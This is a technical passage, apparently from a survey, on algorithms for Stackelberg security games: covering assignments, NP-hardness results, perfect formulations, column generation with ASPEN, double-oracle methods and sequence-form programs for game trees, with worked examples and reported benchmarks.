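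Korzhyk and colleagues solve this case in polynomial time by working with lotteries over whole assignments. The LP for target t has a variable for every assignment, but its dual has only one variable for each constraint on the attacker and one more for the total probability. Given trial values y(j) for the dual variables, an algorithm must find the assignment whose covered targets have the highest total weight, where the weights are:

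> y(j) [Au(j) − Ac(j)] for every target j other than t
>
> Dc(t) − Du(t) − [Au(t) − Ac(t)] Σ y(j) for target t, summing over the other targets

For pairs, this is a variant of weighted matching, the problem of choosing edges in a graph that share no endpoints and have the highest total weight. It can be solved in polynomial time, and therefore so can the whole LP. The published formula for the weight of t leaves out Dc(t) − Du(t), the defender's gain from guarding t. The remaining terms cannot be positive, so in a program that copied the formula, guarding t would never raise the total weight.

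With different kinds of guards, the problem is NP-hard even if the graph is bipartite and the game is zero-sum. The proof is a reduction from satisfiability that uses larger versions of the four-flight cycle. Each variable has a ring of targets and two kinds of guard, one for "true" and one for "false". The "true" guards can cover every other pair of neighbouring targets in the ring, and the "false" guards can cover the pairs in between, so covering the whole ring without wasting a guard takes all the guards of one kind. The guards of the other kind are then free to cover a pair of targets for any clause that their literal satisfies. Extra pairs of targets occupy any guards left over. The defender can cover every target if and only if some setting of the variables satisfies every clause.

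### Three or more targets

Once a guard can cover three targets, the problem is NP-hard even with identical guards and zero-sum payoffs. The proof reduces exact cover by triples to this problem. Exact cover asks whether some of the triples in a given list together contain every element exactly once. Each element becomes a target and each triple a schedule, and there is one guard for every three targets. The defender can prevent all losses only if such a cover exists.

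False coverage appears here too. With the schedules {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 6} and {3, 5, 6}, two guards can cover at most five of the six targets, because any two schedules share a target. Yet if each schedule has probability 0.5, the coverage of every target adds up to 1.

The results for one attacker type are:

| Guards | Single targets | Pairs, bipartite | Any pairs | Three or more targets |
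|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Different | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The two triangles show that unimplementable coverage and NP-hardness are separate problems, since a simple program can give the wrong answer for a game that a better method solves quickly.

### The difficulty lies in the guards' constraints

Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, explains the pattern in this table. Fix the set of assignments available to the defender and let the payoffs vary, provided that covering a target always makes an attack there strictly better for her and strictly worse for the attacker. Xu proves that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these problems yields one for the others:

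- given a non-negative weight for each target, find the assignment whose covered targets have the highest total weight
- solve every zero-sum game with these assignments
- find a strong Stackelberg equilibrium of every game with these assignments

The same is true of finding the Nash equilibrium that is best or worst for the defender, which is NP-hard in general two-player games.

Xu gets from weighted assignments to the equilibrium using the dual LPs that Korzhyk and colleagues used for pairs. An algorithm for the equilibrium of general games also solves zero-sum games, which are a special case. The step from zero-sum games back to weighted assignments is the surprising one, because solving a game seems to be a much more specific problem than maximising an arbitrary weighted sum.

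Xu makes this step by using a zero-sum game to test a given coverage c. The defender gets 0 from an attack on target j if it is unguarded and 1/c(j) if it is guarded. When c(j) = 0, she instead gets 1 if it is unguarded and 2 if it is guarded. If she could achieve coverage c, her expected payoff would be exactly 1 whichever target was attacked. The value of the game is therefore at least 1 exactly when some lottery covers every target at least as well as c. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver proved that an algorithm that can test any point in this way can also be used to maximise any linear function over the points that pass.

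The complexity of a security game therefore depends on what the guards can do:

| What the guards can do | Finding the best weighted assignment | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Any guard covers any one target | Pick the largest weights | Polynomial |
| Each guard covers one target from a list | Weighted bipartite matching | Polynomial |
| Patrol boats move between points over time | Minimum-cost flow | Polynomial |
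| A guard covers a junction and all its neighbours | Weighted dominating set | NP-hard |
| Teams of screening machines check passengers | Packing, which includes independent set | NP-hard |

The problems in the last two rows remain hard when the payoffs are zero-sum, and general payoffs add no serious difficulty to the first three as long as there is one attacker type. Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk proved that with several types, the game is NP-hard even when any guard can cover any one target. Picking the largest weights is still easy in that case, so the difficulty comes from having several attacker types. Xu's theorem does not cover such games.

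The theorem also concerns all possible payoffs for a given set of assignments, and games with particular payoffs can be easy to solve. Xu gives the example of a network in which a road joins every pair of junctions. The roads are the targets, and a guard at a junction covers every road that meets it. Finding the best assignment for arbitrary weights on the roads is NP-hard, but if all the roads are equally valuable, placing the guards at random junctions is optimal.

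### Perfect formulations

Each triangle needs only one more constraint. Any assignment can be described with no two guards sharing a target, by letting one of them cover a single target where necessary. At most one guard in each triangle then covers a pair. If the program limits the total probability of the pairs in each triangle to 1, the highest equal coverage it allows is 5/6 at every target. The defender can achieve this by leaving out a random target.

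For every odd set of k targets, the total probability of the pairs inside the set can be at most (k − 1)/2. Jack Edmonds proved in 1965 that constraints of this kind are enough to describe matchings exactly. They give a perfect formulation, which is a set of linear constraints whose feasible region has only whole-number assignments at its corners. Every point in the region is then a weighted average of assignments, so the defender can implement any coverage that the constraints allow.

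Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues (2024) build a general method on this idea in the journal version of *Playing Stackelberg security games in perfect formulations*. They add the perfect formulation to ERASER, SDOBSS or MIP-p-S, solve the program for the coverage, then recover a lottery. There may be exponentially many odd-set constraints, so the solver starts without them and repeatedly adds any that the current solution violates. A polynomial-time algorithm can find these violated constraints.

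To recover the lottery, they solve an LP in which x(i) is the probability of assignment i, g(j) is the coverage still missing at target j and u is the unused probability:

> minimise Σ g(j) + u
>
> subject to Σ x(i) + g(j) = c(j) for every target j, summing over the assignments that cover j,
>
> Σ x(i) + u = 1 over all assignments, with all variables non-negative

The minimum is 0 exactly when the coverage is implementable. The LP starts with a few assignments and adds others as they become useful. Finding the next assignment is again a problem of weighted assignments, so for pairs it is a matching problem.

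Like comb sampling, this method typically produces a lottery over few assignments, which can help an attacker who watches the guards. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2017) instead proposes the most random lottery with the same coverage. The defender can draw an assignment from this lottery without listing them all. Doing this in polynomial time requires an efficient way to compute weighted sums over all feasible assignments, which can be much harder than finding the best one.

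Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues compared their method with column generation on D2, which works with whole assignments from the start, on games with several attacker types and a three-hour limit. When each guard covered one of up to 50 targets, their method with MIP-p-S or ERASER solved 90% of the games in under 100 seconds, while D2 needed more than three hours to reach that share. In one game with 40 targets, 20 guards and eight types, ERASER took 456 seconds and MIP-p-S took 832, while D2 still had a gap of 34% after three hours. Recovering the lottery took about 0.02 seconds.

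Another test used a game in which the defender protects a spanning tree, a set of links that keeps a network connected, and the attacker hits one link. MIP-p-S solved 80% of these games within 20 seconds and all of them within 17 minutes. D2 needed more than an hour to solve 80% and failed on about a tenth. D2 was competitive on small games. In one network with 40 nodes and two attacker types, it took 4 seconds, compared with 13 for MIP-p-S.

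Further tests included problems with pairs of adjacent targets and problems where guards had to be shared fairly among population groups. MIP-p-S was nearly always the fastest of the three programs. For pairs with evenly spread payoffs, its relaxation was on average within 0.06% of the optimum, compared with 62% for ERASER. MIP-p-S probably has a smaller advantage over column generation than these tests suggest, because they used the original D2. The same researchers later found a tightened version of D2 to be about five times as fast in a different game.

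The method also needs a perfect formulation that is usable in computation. One exists for any set of assignments, but if finding a maximum-weight assignment is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the violated constraints unless P = NP. Games where schedules cover three targets, or where they cover two but the guards differ, therefore need other methods, such as column generation with branching.

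### How to detect unimplementable coverage

The defender doesn't need to test whether the program's coverage can be carried out if each guard covers one target, or if the limits divide into two groups in which any two lists are nested or disjoint. Otherwise she does. If partial schedules are allowed, the program's feasible region contains all implementable coverage, so a solution that passes the test is optimal, and the value of one that fails is an upper bound on what she can achieve.

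Many coverages can be shown to be unimplementable by adding up the coverage of all the targets. In the flight example, the total is 4, but no assignment covers more than three flights. In the two-triangle example, the total is 6 and the maximum is 5. Sometimes the targets must be weighted differently, but for any unimplementable coverage there are weights that make its weighted total higher than that of any assignment.

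Coverage probabilities can meet every requirement when each is checked separately and still be impossible to carry out. *Decomposition of Probability Marginals for Security Games in Max-Flow/Min-Cut Systems* (2022) studies a related problem in which certain sets of locations must each contain a guard with a required probability. Suppose three checkpoints each have a guard with probability 0.5, and every two of them must always have at least one guard between them. The probabilities in each pair add up to 1, which is enough for that pair alone. But meeting all three requirements means guarding at least two checkpoints every day, and the average number of guards is only 1.5. The paper looks for systems in which checking each set separately is enough.

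The LP for recovering a lottery gives a complete test, but its solution is not a safe repair when the test fails. For the four flights, the minimum total shortfall is 1, because every assignment misses one flight. The LP minimizes only this total, which is the same whether each flight is missed a quarter of the time or one flight is missed every day. The simplex method returns a corner of the feasible region, so it would give a single fixed assignment and leave one flight permanently unguarded.

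A better measure is the largest share of the promised coverage that the defender can deliver at every target:

> maximise v
>
> subject to Σ x(i) ≥ v c(j) for every target j with c(j) > 0, summing over the assignments that cover j,
>
> Σ x(i) = 1 over all assignments, with x(i) ≥ 0

If v is below 1, the coverage cannot be carried out. For the four flights, v is 0.75, which is also the value of Xu's test game. The test game's solution spreads the shortfall evenly without accounting for the payoffs, so the defender still has to solve the security game again with the correct constraints. When flight A was worth three times as much as the others, even coverage of 0.75 gave her an expected loss of 0.75 instead of 0.3.

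If v is at least 1, the lottery covers every target at least as well as promised. Guards who can skip a target can reduce its coverage to exactly the promised level. If they cannot, the defender should recompute the attacker's best response, because extra coverage at the target she wants him to attack may lead him to attack one where he does more damage.

These LPs are easy to solve when all the assignments fit in memory. For larger games the test needs column generation and can be as hard as solving the game itself. A faster check is to draw several thousand rosters with the software that will produce the real ones and compare the results with the intended coverage. This check should count the days on which each target has at least one guard. Counting guard visits would repeat ERASER-C's mistake, since each of the four flights gets one marshal per day on average.

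## Column generation for games too large to list

With 1,000 schedules and ten air marshals, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ guard assignments, far too many for a linear program with a variable for each. A program over coverage probabilities would be small enough, but when guards follow schedules, its solution may be impossible to carry out. Column generation uses whole assignments, so the guards can always carry out its solution, but it includes only a few of them in the program at a time. Against one attacker type, some optimal lottery uses no more assignments than there are targets, so a few are enough if the method can find the right ones.

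### The procedure

With one attacker type, the defender fixes the target t that she wants him to attack and sets up the LP for that target, with a variable x(i) for each guard assignment i. Optimisers call a variable and its coefficients a column, so a column here is a guard assignment, which was a row of the payoff table. Write D(i, j) and A(i, j) for the defender's and attacker's payoffs when she uses assignment i and he attacks target j. The method then repeats four steps:

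1. Solve the LP using only a short list of assignments. This smaller LP is the master problem.
2. Read its dual values, which measure how much each constraint affects the optimum. There is a value y(j) ≥ 0 for the constraint that target t must attract the attacker at least as much as target j, and a value b for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1.
3. Search all assignments, listed or not, for the one with the highest reduced cost:

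> D(i, t) + Σ y(j) [A(i, t) − A(i, j)] − b, summing over the other targets j

4. If the highest reduced cost is positive, add that assignment to the list and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

Step 3 is called pricing. An assignment helps if it protects target t or if it makes the other targets less attractive, which leaves room to protect t more often. The reduced cost adds these two benefits and subtracts b, which equals the master's current value. If no assignment has a positive reduced cost, the dual values satisfy every constraint of the full LP's dual, so the current lottery is optimal among all lotteries that make t the attacker's choice.

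### Pricing in the three-target game

In the game with one guard and three targets, suppose the defender wants the attacker to choose target 1. The LP has these coefficients:

| Assignment | Defender's payoff | Attacker's gain from choosing 1 over 2 | Attacker's gain from choosing 1 over 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 | 0 | −6 | −2 |
| Guard 2 | −4 | 10 | 8 |
| Guard 3 | −4 | 4 | 10 |

The list starts with "guard 2" and "guard 3". Any mixture of the two leaves target 1 open and gives the defender −4. The attacker strictly prefers target 1, so y(2) and y(3) are 0 and b is −4. "Guard 1" has a reduced cost of 0 + 4 = 4, so it joins the list.

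Solving the new master gives "guard 1" probability 0.625 and "guard 2" probability 0.375, which raises the value to −1.5. The attacker is now indifferent between targets 1 and 2. The dual values are y(2) = 0.25, y(3) = 0 and b = −1.5. The reduced cost of "guard 3" is −4 + 0.25 × 4 + 1.5 = −1.5, and the two assignments in use have reduced costs of 0, so the method stops. The plan is the same as the one from the LP over coverage probabilities.

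"Guard 3" did not have to be in the list. If the list had started with only "guard 2", the method would have added "guard 1" next, and the final pricing step would have rejected "guard 3" without ever adding it to the master. In a large game, the method rejects almost all assignments this way.

Column generation can also avoid pricing assignments one at a time, because each guarded target adds its own weight to an assignment's score. With the final dual values, an assignment that guards nothing scores −3 before subtracting b. Guarding target 1 or target 2 adds 1.5, and guarding target 3 adds nothing. Pricing therefore means finding the assignment with the highest total weight. If ten guards can each cover any one of a hundred targets, the best assignment covers the ten targets with the largest weights, which can be found by sorting a hundred numbers instead of comparing 17 trillion assignments.

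In each round, pricing also gives an upper bound on the full LP's value, which is the master's value plus the highest reduced cost. This bound is −4 + 4 = 0 in the first round and −1.5 in the last. A user who would accept a slightly suboptimal plan can stop once the bound is close to the master's value.

Solvers use different sign conventions for dual values, so it is easy to get a sign wrong. Code that reads b as +4 in the first round would compute a reduced cost of −4 for "guard 1" and stop immediately, with a plan worth −4 instead of −1.5.

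The method also needs a starting list that gives the master a feasible solution. "Guard 1" alone does not, because the attacker would then prefer target 2. When the master is infeasible, the solver can return non-negative constraint weights that prove it, and a step called Farkas pricing searches for an assignment that invalidates the proof. Here the solver could put a weight of 1 on the first attacker constraint. "Guard 2" scores 10 on that constraint, so the search adds it to the list. Farkas pricing can also rule out a target. In the LP for target 3, equal weights on the two constraints give the three assignments scores of −2, −6 and −16. All are negative, so no lottery can make the attacker choose target 3.

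### ASPEN and the air marshals

*Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules* (Jain, Kardes and colleagues, 2010) introduced ASPEN, a solver built on this procedure. ASPEN uses branch and price, which is branch and bound with column generation inside the branches. IRIS, the system then in use, handled only international trips with one outbound and one return flight. US carriers also flew more than 27,000 domestic flights a day. Marshals on those routes often fly longer tours, which ERASER-C could not schedule correctly.

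Jain and colleagues give an example with five flights arranged in a ring. Each marshal covers two neighbouring flights, and no flight may carry two marshals. Even with three marshals available, only two can work at once, so one flight is always uncovered. The best random assignment leaves each flight uncovered a fifth of the time, but ERASER-C returns an impossible solution in which all five are always covered.

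In each branch of its search, ASPEN fixes the attacked target and solves the corresponding LP by column generation. To decide which branches to try, it first uses a version of ORIGAMI to solve an easier game, which keeps the number of guards and the length of the longest schedule but largely ignores which targets can share a schedule. The solution gives an upper bound on the defender's payoff for each target in the attack set and proves that she cannot make the attacker choose any target outside it. ASPEN starts with the target that has the highest bound and stops when the payoff of its best plan is at least as high as the next bound.

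In the three-target game, the bounds are −1.5 for target 1 and −5 for target 2, so one LP is enough. The bounds are much less useful when schedules conflict. In the five-flight example, the defender gets 1 if the attacked flight has a marshal and −5 if not. The easier game allows full coverage, so every flight has a bound of 1. The true value is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so ASPEN has to solve all five LPs.

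For pricing, ASPEN represents marshals as flow through a network. Each schedule is a path from a source to a sink that passes through a link for each of its flights. The dual values determine the weights on these links. An extra path carries idle marshals. A constraint limits the total flow through all links for the same flight to 1.

A feasible flow is a feasible assignment only if it is a whole-number flow, although Jain and colleagues state that every feasible flow is one. An ordinary network-flow problem always has a whole-number optimum, but the constraint linking different paths removes that guarantee. In the five-flight example, sending half a marshal along each of the five paths satisfies every constraint and covers all five flights. Accepting such a flow as a column would repeat ERASER-C's error. Pricing therefore needs integer variables, and with arbitrary schedules it is NP-hard.

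The 2010 tests used 15 random games per setting and a 30-minute limit. On games with paired flights, where ERASER-C could also be used, ASPEN was up to six times as fast. ERASER-C's times included finding a lottery for its coverage. With 200 flights and 600 schedules, ASPEN generated between 126 and 327 columns on average, depending on the number of marshals. A standard branch-and-price method, which used LP relaxations for its bounds, generated between 1,393 and 1,976 columns within the time limit.

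ASPEN also solved games with 1,000 schedules of up to five flights each, for which no other correct method was fast enough for comparison. With 20 marshals and five flights per schedule, it needed 1,124 columns on average. These results were a large advance, but in 2017 *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* still listed the air marshals' problem among the applications that existing methods could not solve satisfactorily at the required size.

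### Several attacker types

With several attacker types, fixing a target for each type would produce too many LPs. Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues instead apply branch and price to D2, the small big-M program. They branch on the 0/1 variables for each type's choice of target and use column generation to solve the LP relaxation at every node.

All types face the same lottery, so each round has one pricing problem, however many types there are. The weight of a target is the sum of its weights for the separate types. Because the defender in their game has a fixed budget for protecting targets, pricing is a knapsack problem of finding the set of targets with the highest total weight that fits the budget. A greedy rule that ranks targets by weight per unit of budget used usually finds a useful column quickly. When it fails, an exact solver has to find one or prove that none exists.

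The cuts that tighten D2 do not change the coefficients of the guard assignments, so they improve the bounds without making pricing harder.

The tests covered 45 games with 20 to 40 targets and two to six types. The tightened program solved 90% of them in under 450 seconds each, while D2 needed up to 2,480 seconds per game to solve the same share. Within an hour, the tightened program solved 98% of the games and D2 about 90%, a difference of only about four games, so the speed-up is the stronger evidence. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the speed-up, giving it as twofold in the literature review and more than fivefold in the experiments and conclusions.

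The researchers also tested several settings:

- Starting with one column was slightly slower than starting with 40 or 80. They settled on one starting column per target.
- Adding one column per round worked better than adding five or ten, which made the master larger without helping enough.
- Farkas pricing slowed the search, so they left it out of the main comparison and used extra starting columns instead.

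The last choice can make a feasible branch look infeasible. The paper's appendix suggests that this should not happen if the list includes, for each target, an assignment that protects it alone, but that isn't always enough. With two guards in the three-target game, the defender can make the attacker choose target 3 by covering target 1 at least 80% of the time and target 2 at least two thirds of the time. Assignments that protect one target at a time provide a total coverage of only 1, so the branch looks infeasible until "guard 1 and 2" is added to the list.

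They also compared branch and price with Benders decomposition, which had to list every set of targets within the budget. On games with 10 or 15 targets, branch and price solved every game within 105 seconds, while Benders decomposition solved 80% in that time. But Benders decomposition used the original D2, so some of the difference comes from the cuts.

### When the attacker also has too many actions

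In all these games the attacker picks one target from a list. If he instead chooses a route through a city, his actions may also be too many to list. The double-oracle method keeps a short list of actions for each player and extends both lists.

Iwashita, Ohori and colleagues describe the double oracle method in *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games with Cut-Based Graph Contraction*, for zero-sum games in which the defender places checkpoints on roads. The method keeps a list of actions for each player. Each round solves the game restricted to these lists, which gives a mixed strategy for each player. One search, or oracle, then finds the defender's best response to the attacker's strategy among all her possible checkpoint assignments, and a second finds the attacker's best response to her strategy among all his routes. Any new actions are added to the lists, and the method stops when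 neither search finds an improvement.

Suppose the defender in the three-target game loses exactly what the attacker gains. The method then runs as follows:

| Round | Defender's list | Attacker's list | Defender's loss | New action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guard 1 | Attack 1 | 0 | Attack 2 |
| 2 | Guard 1 | Attack 1, attack 2 | 6 | Guard 2 |
| 3 | Guard 1, guard 2 | Attack 1, attack 2 | 3.75 | None |

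In round 3, the defender guards target 1 with probability 0.625, and the attacker attacks it with probability 0.375. Attacking target 3 would give him only 2, and moving the guard there would raise her loss to 7.5, so the algorithm never adds either action to a player's list.

RUGGED, an early solver of this kind, used mixed-integer programs for both searches, which often took most of its running time. SNARES ran fast heuristics first and solved a game on Mumbai's road network, with 9,503 junctions and 20,416 road segments. Iwashita and colleagues found that changing the number of targets or checkpoints, or even moving the attacker's starting points, could increase the running time sharply, and some runs could take days.

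Their own method allows checkpoints only on a chosen set of roads and merges the rest of the network. The attacker keeps all his routes, so the protection the method computes also holds on the full network. Leaving out some of the defender's strategies can only make the result too pessimistic. It is riskier to leave out attacker strategies, because the plan may be vulnerable to one of them.

### Why the stopping test fails in non-zero-sum games

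In a zero-sum game, the two searches bound the value from above and below, so the solution is optimal if neither finds an improvement. This guarantee fails in a non-zero-sum game, because the defender may want to induce an action that is not on the attacker's list.

The method can stop before finding the leader's best commitment, as the 2x2 game with rows U and D shows. The leader's list starts with only U and the follower's with only L, so she plays U and gets 2. His best response to U is L, which is already on his list. In the LP for L, adding D would lower her payoff, so its reduced cost is 1 − 2 = −1. Both searches are exact, but neither finds anything to add, so the method stops at 2. Her best commitment is worth 3.5, but it requires the follower to play R, which is not on his list.

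A missing attacker action can also make the restricted value too high. If the attacker's list in the three-target game, with its original payoffs, contains only targets 2 and 3, the restricted optimum covers them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. In that solution he attacks target 3 and the defender gets −0.75. In the full game, he would attack the unguarded target 1 and she would get −4.

To be certain of the optimum, the defender must complete the pricing for every response she might induce. ASPEN can do this, or rule out responses with bounds, because there is only one response per target. When the responses are routes, there may be exponentially many.

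### Placing sensors in a network

Lin, Zhang and colleagues faced this problem in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (August 2026). Their defender places sensors on the links of a network, subject to limits on cost, server load and false alarms. The attacker knows the probability that she chooses each placement, but not which one she has chosen that day. He can attack several targets at once, using at most one route to each. The payoffs are not zero-sum.

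If the attacker knew the placement, he could easily find his best route. The probability of passing every sensor undetected is a product over links, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum, so a shortest-path algorithm finds the best route. This method fails when the defender randomizes over placements. Suppose every route passes two forks, each with a left and a right branch, and the defender blocks both left branches half the time and both right branches the other half. A route that goes the same way at both forks gets through half the time, while one that switches sides never does. No fixed link lengths can reproduce these probabilities.

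Lin and colleagues prove that three problems are NP-hard:

| Problem | Reduction from |
|---|---|
| The attacker's best response to a lottery over placements, even with one route | Maximum cut |
| The defender's best placement against a lottery over attacks | Maximum coverage |
| The defender's optimal commitment | Knapsack |

The first proof extends the fork example. The maximum cut problem is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The network has one fork for each vertex, so a route assigns every vertex to a group. Each edge contributes two placements to the lottery, and a route gets past exactly one of them if the edge's endpoints are in different groups and neither otherwise. The route most likely to succeed therefore gives a maximum cut.

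In the third proof, the attacker always attacks every target, so the defender gains nothing by randomising and buys the most valuable set of sensors she can afford. This is the knapsack problem, which is only weakly NP-hard, so the reduction does not rule out fast algorithms when sensor costs are small whole numbers.

Their method, RGR, uses heuristics to extend both players' lists. It solves one LP for each attacker response on the list, keeps the best solution and uses its dual values to score new placements. A local search called RADAR then looks for a placement with a positive reduced cost. RADAR starts with too many sensors, removes or downgrades them until the placement is feasible, and then tries upgrades and exchanges. For the attacker, RGR collects the best routes against individual placements, adds routes that are short under averaged link lengths, and evaluates every candidate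 against the actual lottery over placements.

On networks small enough for a complete check, the route search found a best response in 99.2% of 1,000 cases, using eight candidates per target from the averaged lengths. Using only the best routes against individual placements succeeded in 53.8% of cases. The next table compares RGR's value for the defender with the value from full enumeration, on 100 games per network type. Differences are percentages of the range of the defender's possible payoffs.

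| Network | Mean difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond, 4 points | 2.058% | 4.340% |
| Diamond, 7 points | 0 | 0 |
| Random, 6 points | 0.041% | 0.819% |
| Random, 7 points | 0.064% | 0.646% |
| Random, 8 points | 0 | 0 |
| All | 0.433% | 4.340% |

The average is low, but about 95% of it comes from the smallest network, which has a few dozen placements. RGR's stopping tests showed essentially no room for improvement on that network. Lin and colleagues suggest that a missing placement, a missing attacker response or the tie-breaking could explain the difference.

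A zero gap in these tests does not certify an optimum, because RGR checks only the actions that its heuristics generate, and only in the LP for the response it has selected. The results on larger networks are therefore hard to interpret. RGR finished every Stackelberg run on networks of nine and ten points with average gaps of at most 0.001, but the four-point network shows that a small gap can accompany a suboptimal plan. The records also omit the starting lists and the limit on the number of rounds, so other researchers cannot repeat the tests exactly.

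### Where column generation stalls

Pricing is often the hardest step. By Xu's theorem, finding the best weighted assignment is as hard as solving the game, so column generation cannot remove the difficulty that schedules create. It replaces one very large LP with a series of smaller combinatorial problems, each of which may be NP-hard. *Security Games with Protection Externalities* (2015) considers guards who also protect neighbouring targets, and its algorithm, CLASPE, needs a mixed-integer program for pricing. Heuristics can find good columns in most rounds, but only an exact search can prove that no improving column remains.

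The last rounds can also be slow. Korzhyk and colleagues give a polynomial-time guarantee for identical guards who each cover up to two targets, but it relies on the ellipsoid method, a different way of solving LPs. Column generation, which repeatedly solves a growing master problem, has no such guarantee and may take many rounds.

Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues tried to speed up convergence with stabilisation, which averages each round's dual values with earlier ones. It brought no significant improvement, and one setting made the search much slower. In some of the slow cases, most of the time went into lowering the upper bound rather than finding a better plan. A defender who stops early may therefore already have a good plan, and the most she could lose by stopping is the gap between that plan's value and the upper bound.

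Column generation avoids listing the defender's assignments, but when there are several attacker types, the search must still handle the combinations of their responses. The tests of branch and price with cuts used at most six types. HUNTER solved games with 200 types, but it needs a list of the defender's actions, and its largest games had only five actions per player. None of these experiments shows that an exact solution is practical when the defender has too many assignments to list and faces dozens of attacker types.

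## Games with several moves

In the games so far, each side acts only once. Real patrols move, and an attacker who sees one pass can change his plan. A payoff table can also describe such a game, but it soon becomes too large. Suppose an attacker watches one guard choose between two places on each of three days and then picks one of two targets. He may see any of eight histories, and a pure strategy assigns a target to each, so he has 2⁸ = 256 pure strategies. If he watches for ten days, the number of pure strategies has 309 digits.

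Only one of these histories occurs, so the attacker makes only one choice. A list with one entry for each combination of history and target has just 16 entries after three days and 2,048 after ten.

### Sequences instead of strategies

A game tree has a node for every position the players can reach. At each node the leader, the follower or chance picks a branch, and each leaf holds a payoff for each player. Nodes that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must act the same way at all of them.

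A sequence is the list of one player's actions on the path to a node. The attacker who watches for three days has 16 non-empty sequences, one for each history and target. This description requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they did or saw.

The leader can express her mixed strategy as a realisation plan, which gives each sequence σ the probability x(σ) that she plays all its actions if the other moves allow them. If a guard goes to the harbour on day one with probability 0.6, and then returns there on day two with probability 0.5, the one-day sequence has a value of 0.6 and the two-day sequence has a value of 0.3. The constraints are linear. The empty sequence has a value of 1, and at each information set the values of the possible continuations must add up to the value of the sequence that leads there.

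For example, suppose a haulier can stay at home or make a trip, and on a trip he chooses the river or the road. A customs service leads by committing to how it searches on each route.

| Outcome | Customs service | Haulier |
|---|---|---|
| He stays at home | 0 | 1 |
| River, light search | 3 | 0 |
| Road, light search | 1 | 2 |
| Either route, strict search | 0 | −1 |

The service would like him to use the river, but he always does better by staying at home. The service's best commitment includes light searches on the road and gives it a payoff of 1.

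### A program over sequences

In 2015, Bošanský and Čermák, in *Sequence-Form Algorithm for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, applied the idea behind DOBSS to sequences. Their MILP has a 0/1 variable q(τ) for each follower sequence τ, which is 1 if he plays it. These variables obey the same constraints as a realisation plan. Write n(z) for the probability that the chance moves allow leaf z, and R(z) for the leader's payoff there. C(σ, τ) is the follower's payoff at the leaves where the sequences σ and τ end, weighted by n(z). The main part of the program is:

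> maximise Σ n(z) p(z) R(z) over all leaves z
>
> subject to v(I) = s(τ) + Σ v(I′) + Σ x(σ) C(σ, τ) for every follower sequence τ,
>
> 0 ≤ s(τ) ≤ (1 − q(τ)) M for every follower sequence τ,
>
> 0 ≤ p(z) ≤ x(σ) and p(z) ≤ q(τ) for the sequences σ and τ that lead to leaf z,
>
> Σ n(z) p(z) = 1 over all leaves z

In the second line, I is the information set where the follower takes the last action of τ, and the sets I′ are those he may reach next. The variable v(I) is his best payoff from I onwards, weighted by the probability that the moves of the leader and chance lead there. The slack s(τ) is how much of this value he loses by choosing the last action of τ instead of the best one. The big-M constraint makes the slack zero for every sequence he plays, so he plays a best response.

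If the customs service always searches lightly, the haulier gets 0 from the river and 2 from the road. His value at that choice is 2, so the river has a slack of 2 and the road has none. At his first choice, staying at home has a slack of 1 and making the trip has none, so he makes the trip and takes the road.

The leaf probability p(z) replaces the product x(σ) q(τ), much as the z variables in DOBSS replace a product, and the last line forces p(z) to equal that product. The 2015 paper omits n(z) from that line, which is wrong when the game has chance moves. For example, if a coin toss decides between leaves worth 2 and 10 to the leader, her expected payoff is 6, but the printed constraint gives 5. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) gives the correct constraint.

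The program grows in proportion to the tree. Bošanský and Čermák tested it on a game in which two patrol units look for an intruder who is crossing a network. He leaves tracks, which he can spend a turn erasing. The times are in seconds:

| Method | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LP per strategy, full payoff table | 89 | 7,764 | – |
| DOBSS, full payoff table | 122 | 3,067 | – |
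| One LP per follower plan, sequence form | 41 | 2,485 | – |
| Sequence-form MILP | 19 | 676 | 22,847 |

With five steps, the MILP was less than five times as fast as DOBSS, although the paper describes the gain on this game as several orders of magnitude. The intruder has only 470 plans even with six steps, so describing them compactly saves little. The gain was much larger on random games. With 4,000 follower plans, the MILP took 0.225 seconds on average, while the older LP method took more than 80 minutes.

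### A faster search that uses signals

The leader gains nothing by sending recommendations in a one-shot game with a single follower, but she may gain in a game tree because the follower has to make his early choices before he hears the later recommendations.

Suppose the customs service tosses a fair coin to decide which route to recommend, and tells the haulier the result only after he has set out. It searches lightly on the recommended route and strictly on the other, so he follows the recommendation. When he decides whether to go, his expected payoff is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, the same as for staying at home. He therefore makes the trip, and the service gets (3 + 1)/2 = 2 instead of 1. If he knew in advance that the service would recommend the river, he would stay at home.

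*Using Correlated Strategies for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2016) uses such plans to find the best commitment without signals. An LP computes the best plan with signals, whose value is an upper bound on the value without them. If the plan never recommends two different actions at the same information set, it is also optimal without signals. Otherwise the algorithm branches on the conflicting actions. In the haulier's game, the first LP has a value of 2 and recommends both routes. Allowing only the river gives 0, because he stays at home, and allowing only the road gives 1, so the best commitment without signals has a value of 1.

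They compared this search with the 2015 program on 844 random games with roughly 300,000 to 3 million follower plans. The simplest version of the search solved 69% of the games in under a second, while the 2015 program solved two that quickly and took more than two minutes on over half. The slowest game took 773 seconds with the simplest version and 2.5 hours with the 2015 program. Another version, which adds 0/1 variables at all the conflicting information sets at once, took at most 57 seconds per game. On the patrol game with six steps, the new methods were only about four times as fast as the 2015 program, partly because their LP grows with the square of the tree's size.

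Adding strategies step by step, as column generation does, is harder in game trees. *Incremental Strategy Generation for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) notes that applying this approach directly usually generates nearly all the strategies, and introduces an algorithm designed for trees.

### What makes a game tree hard

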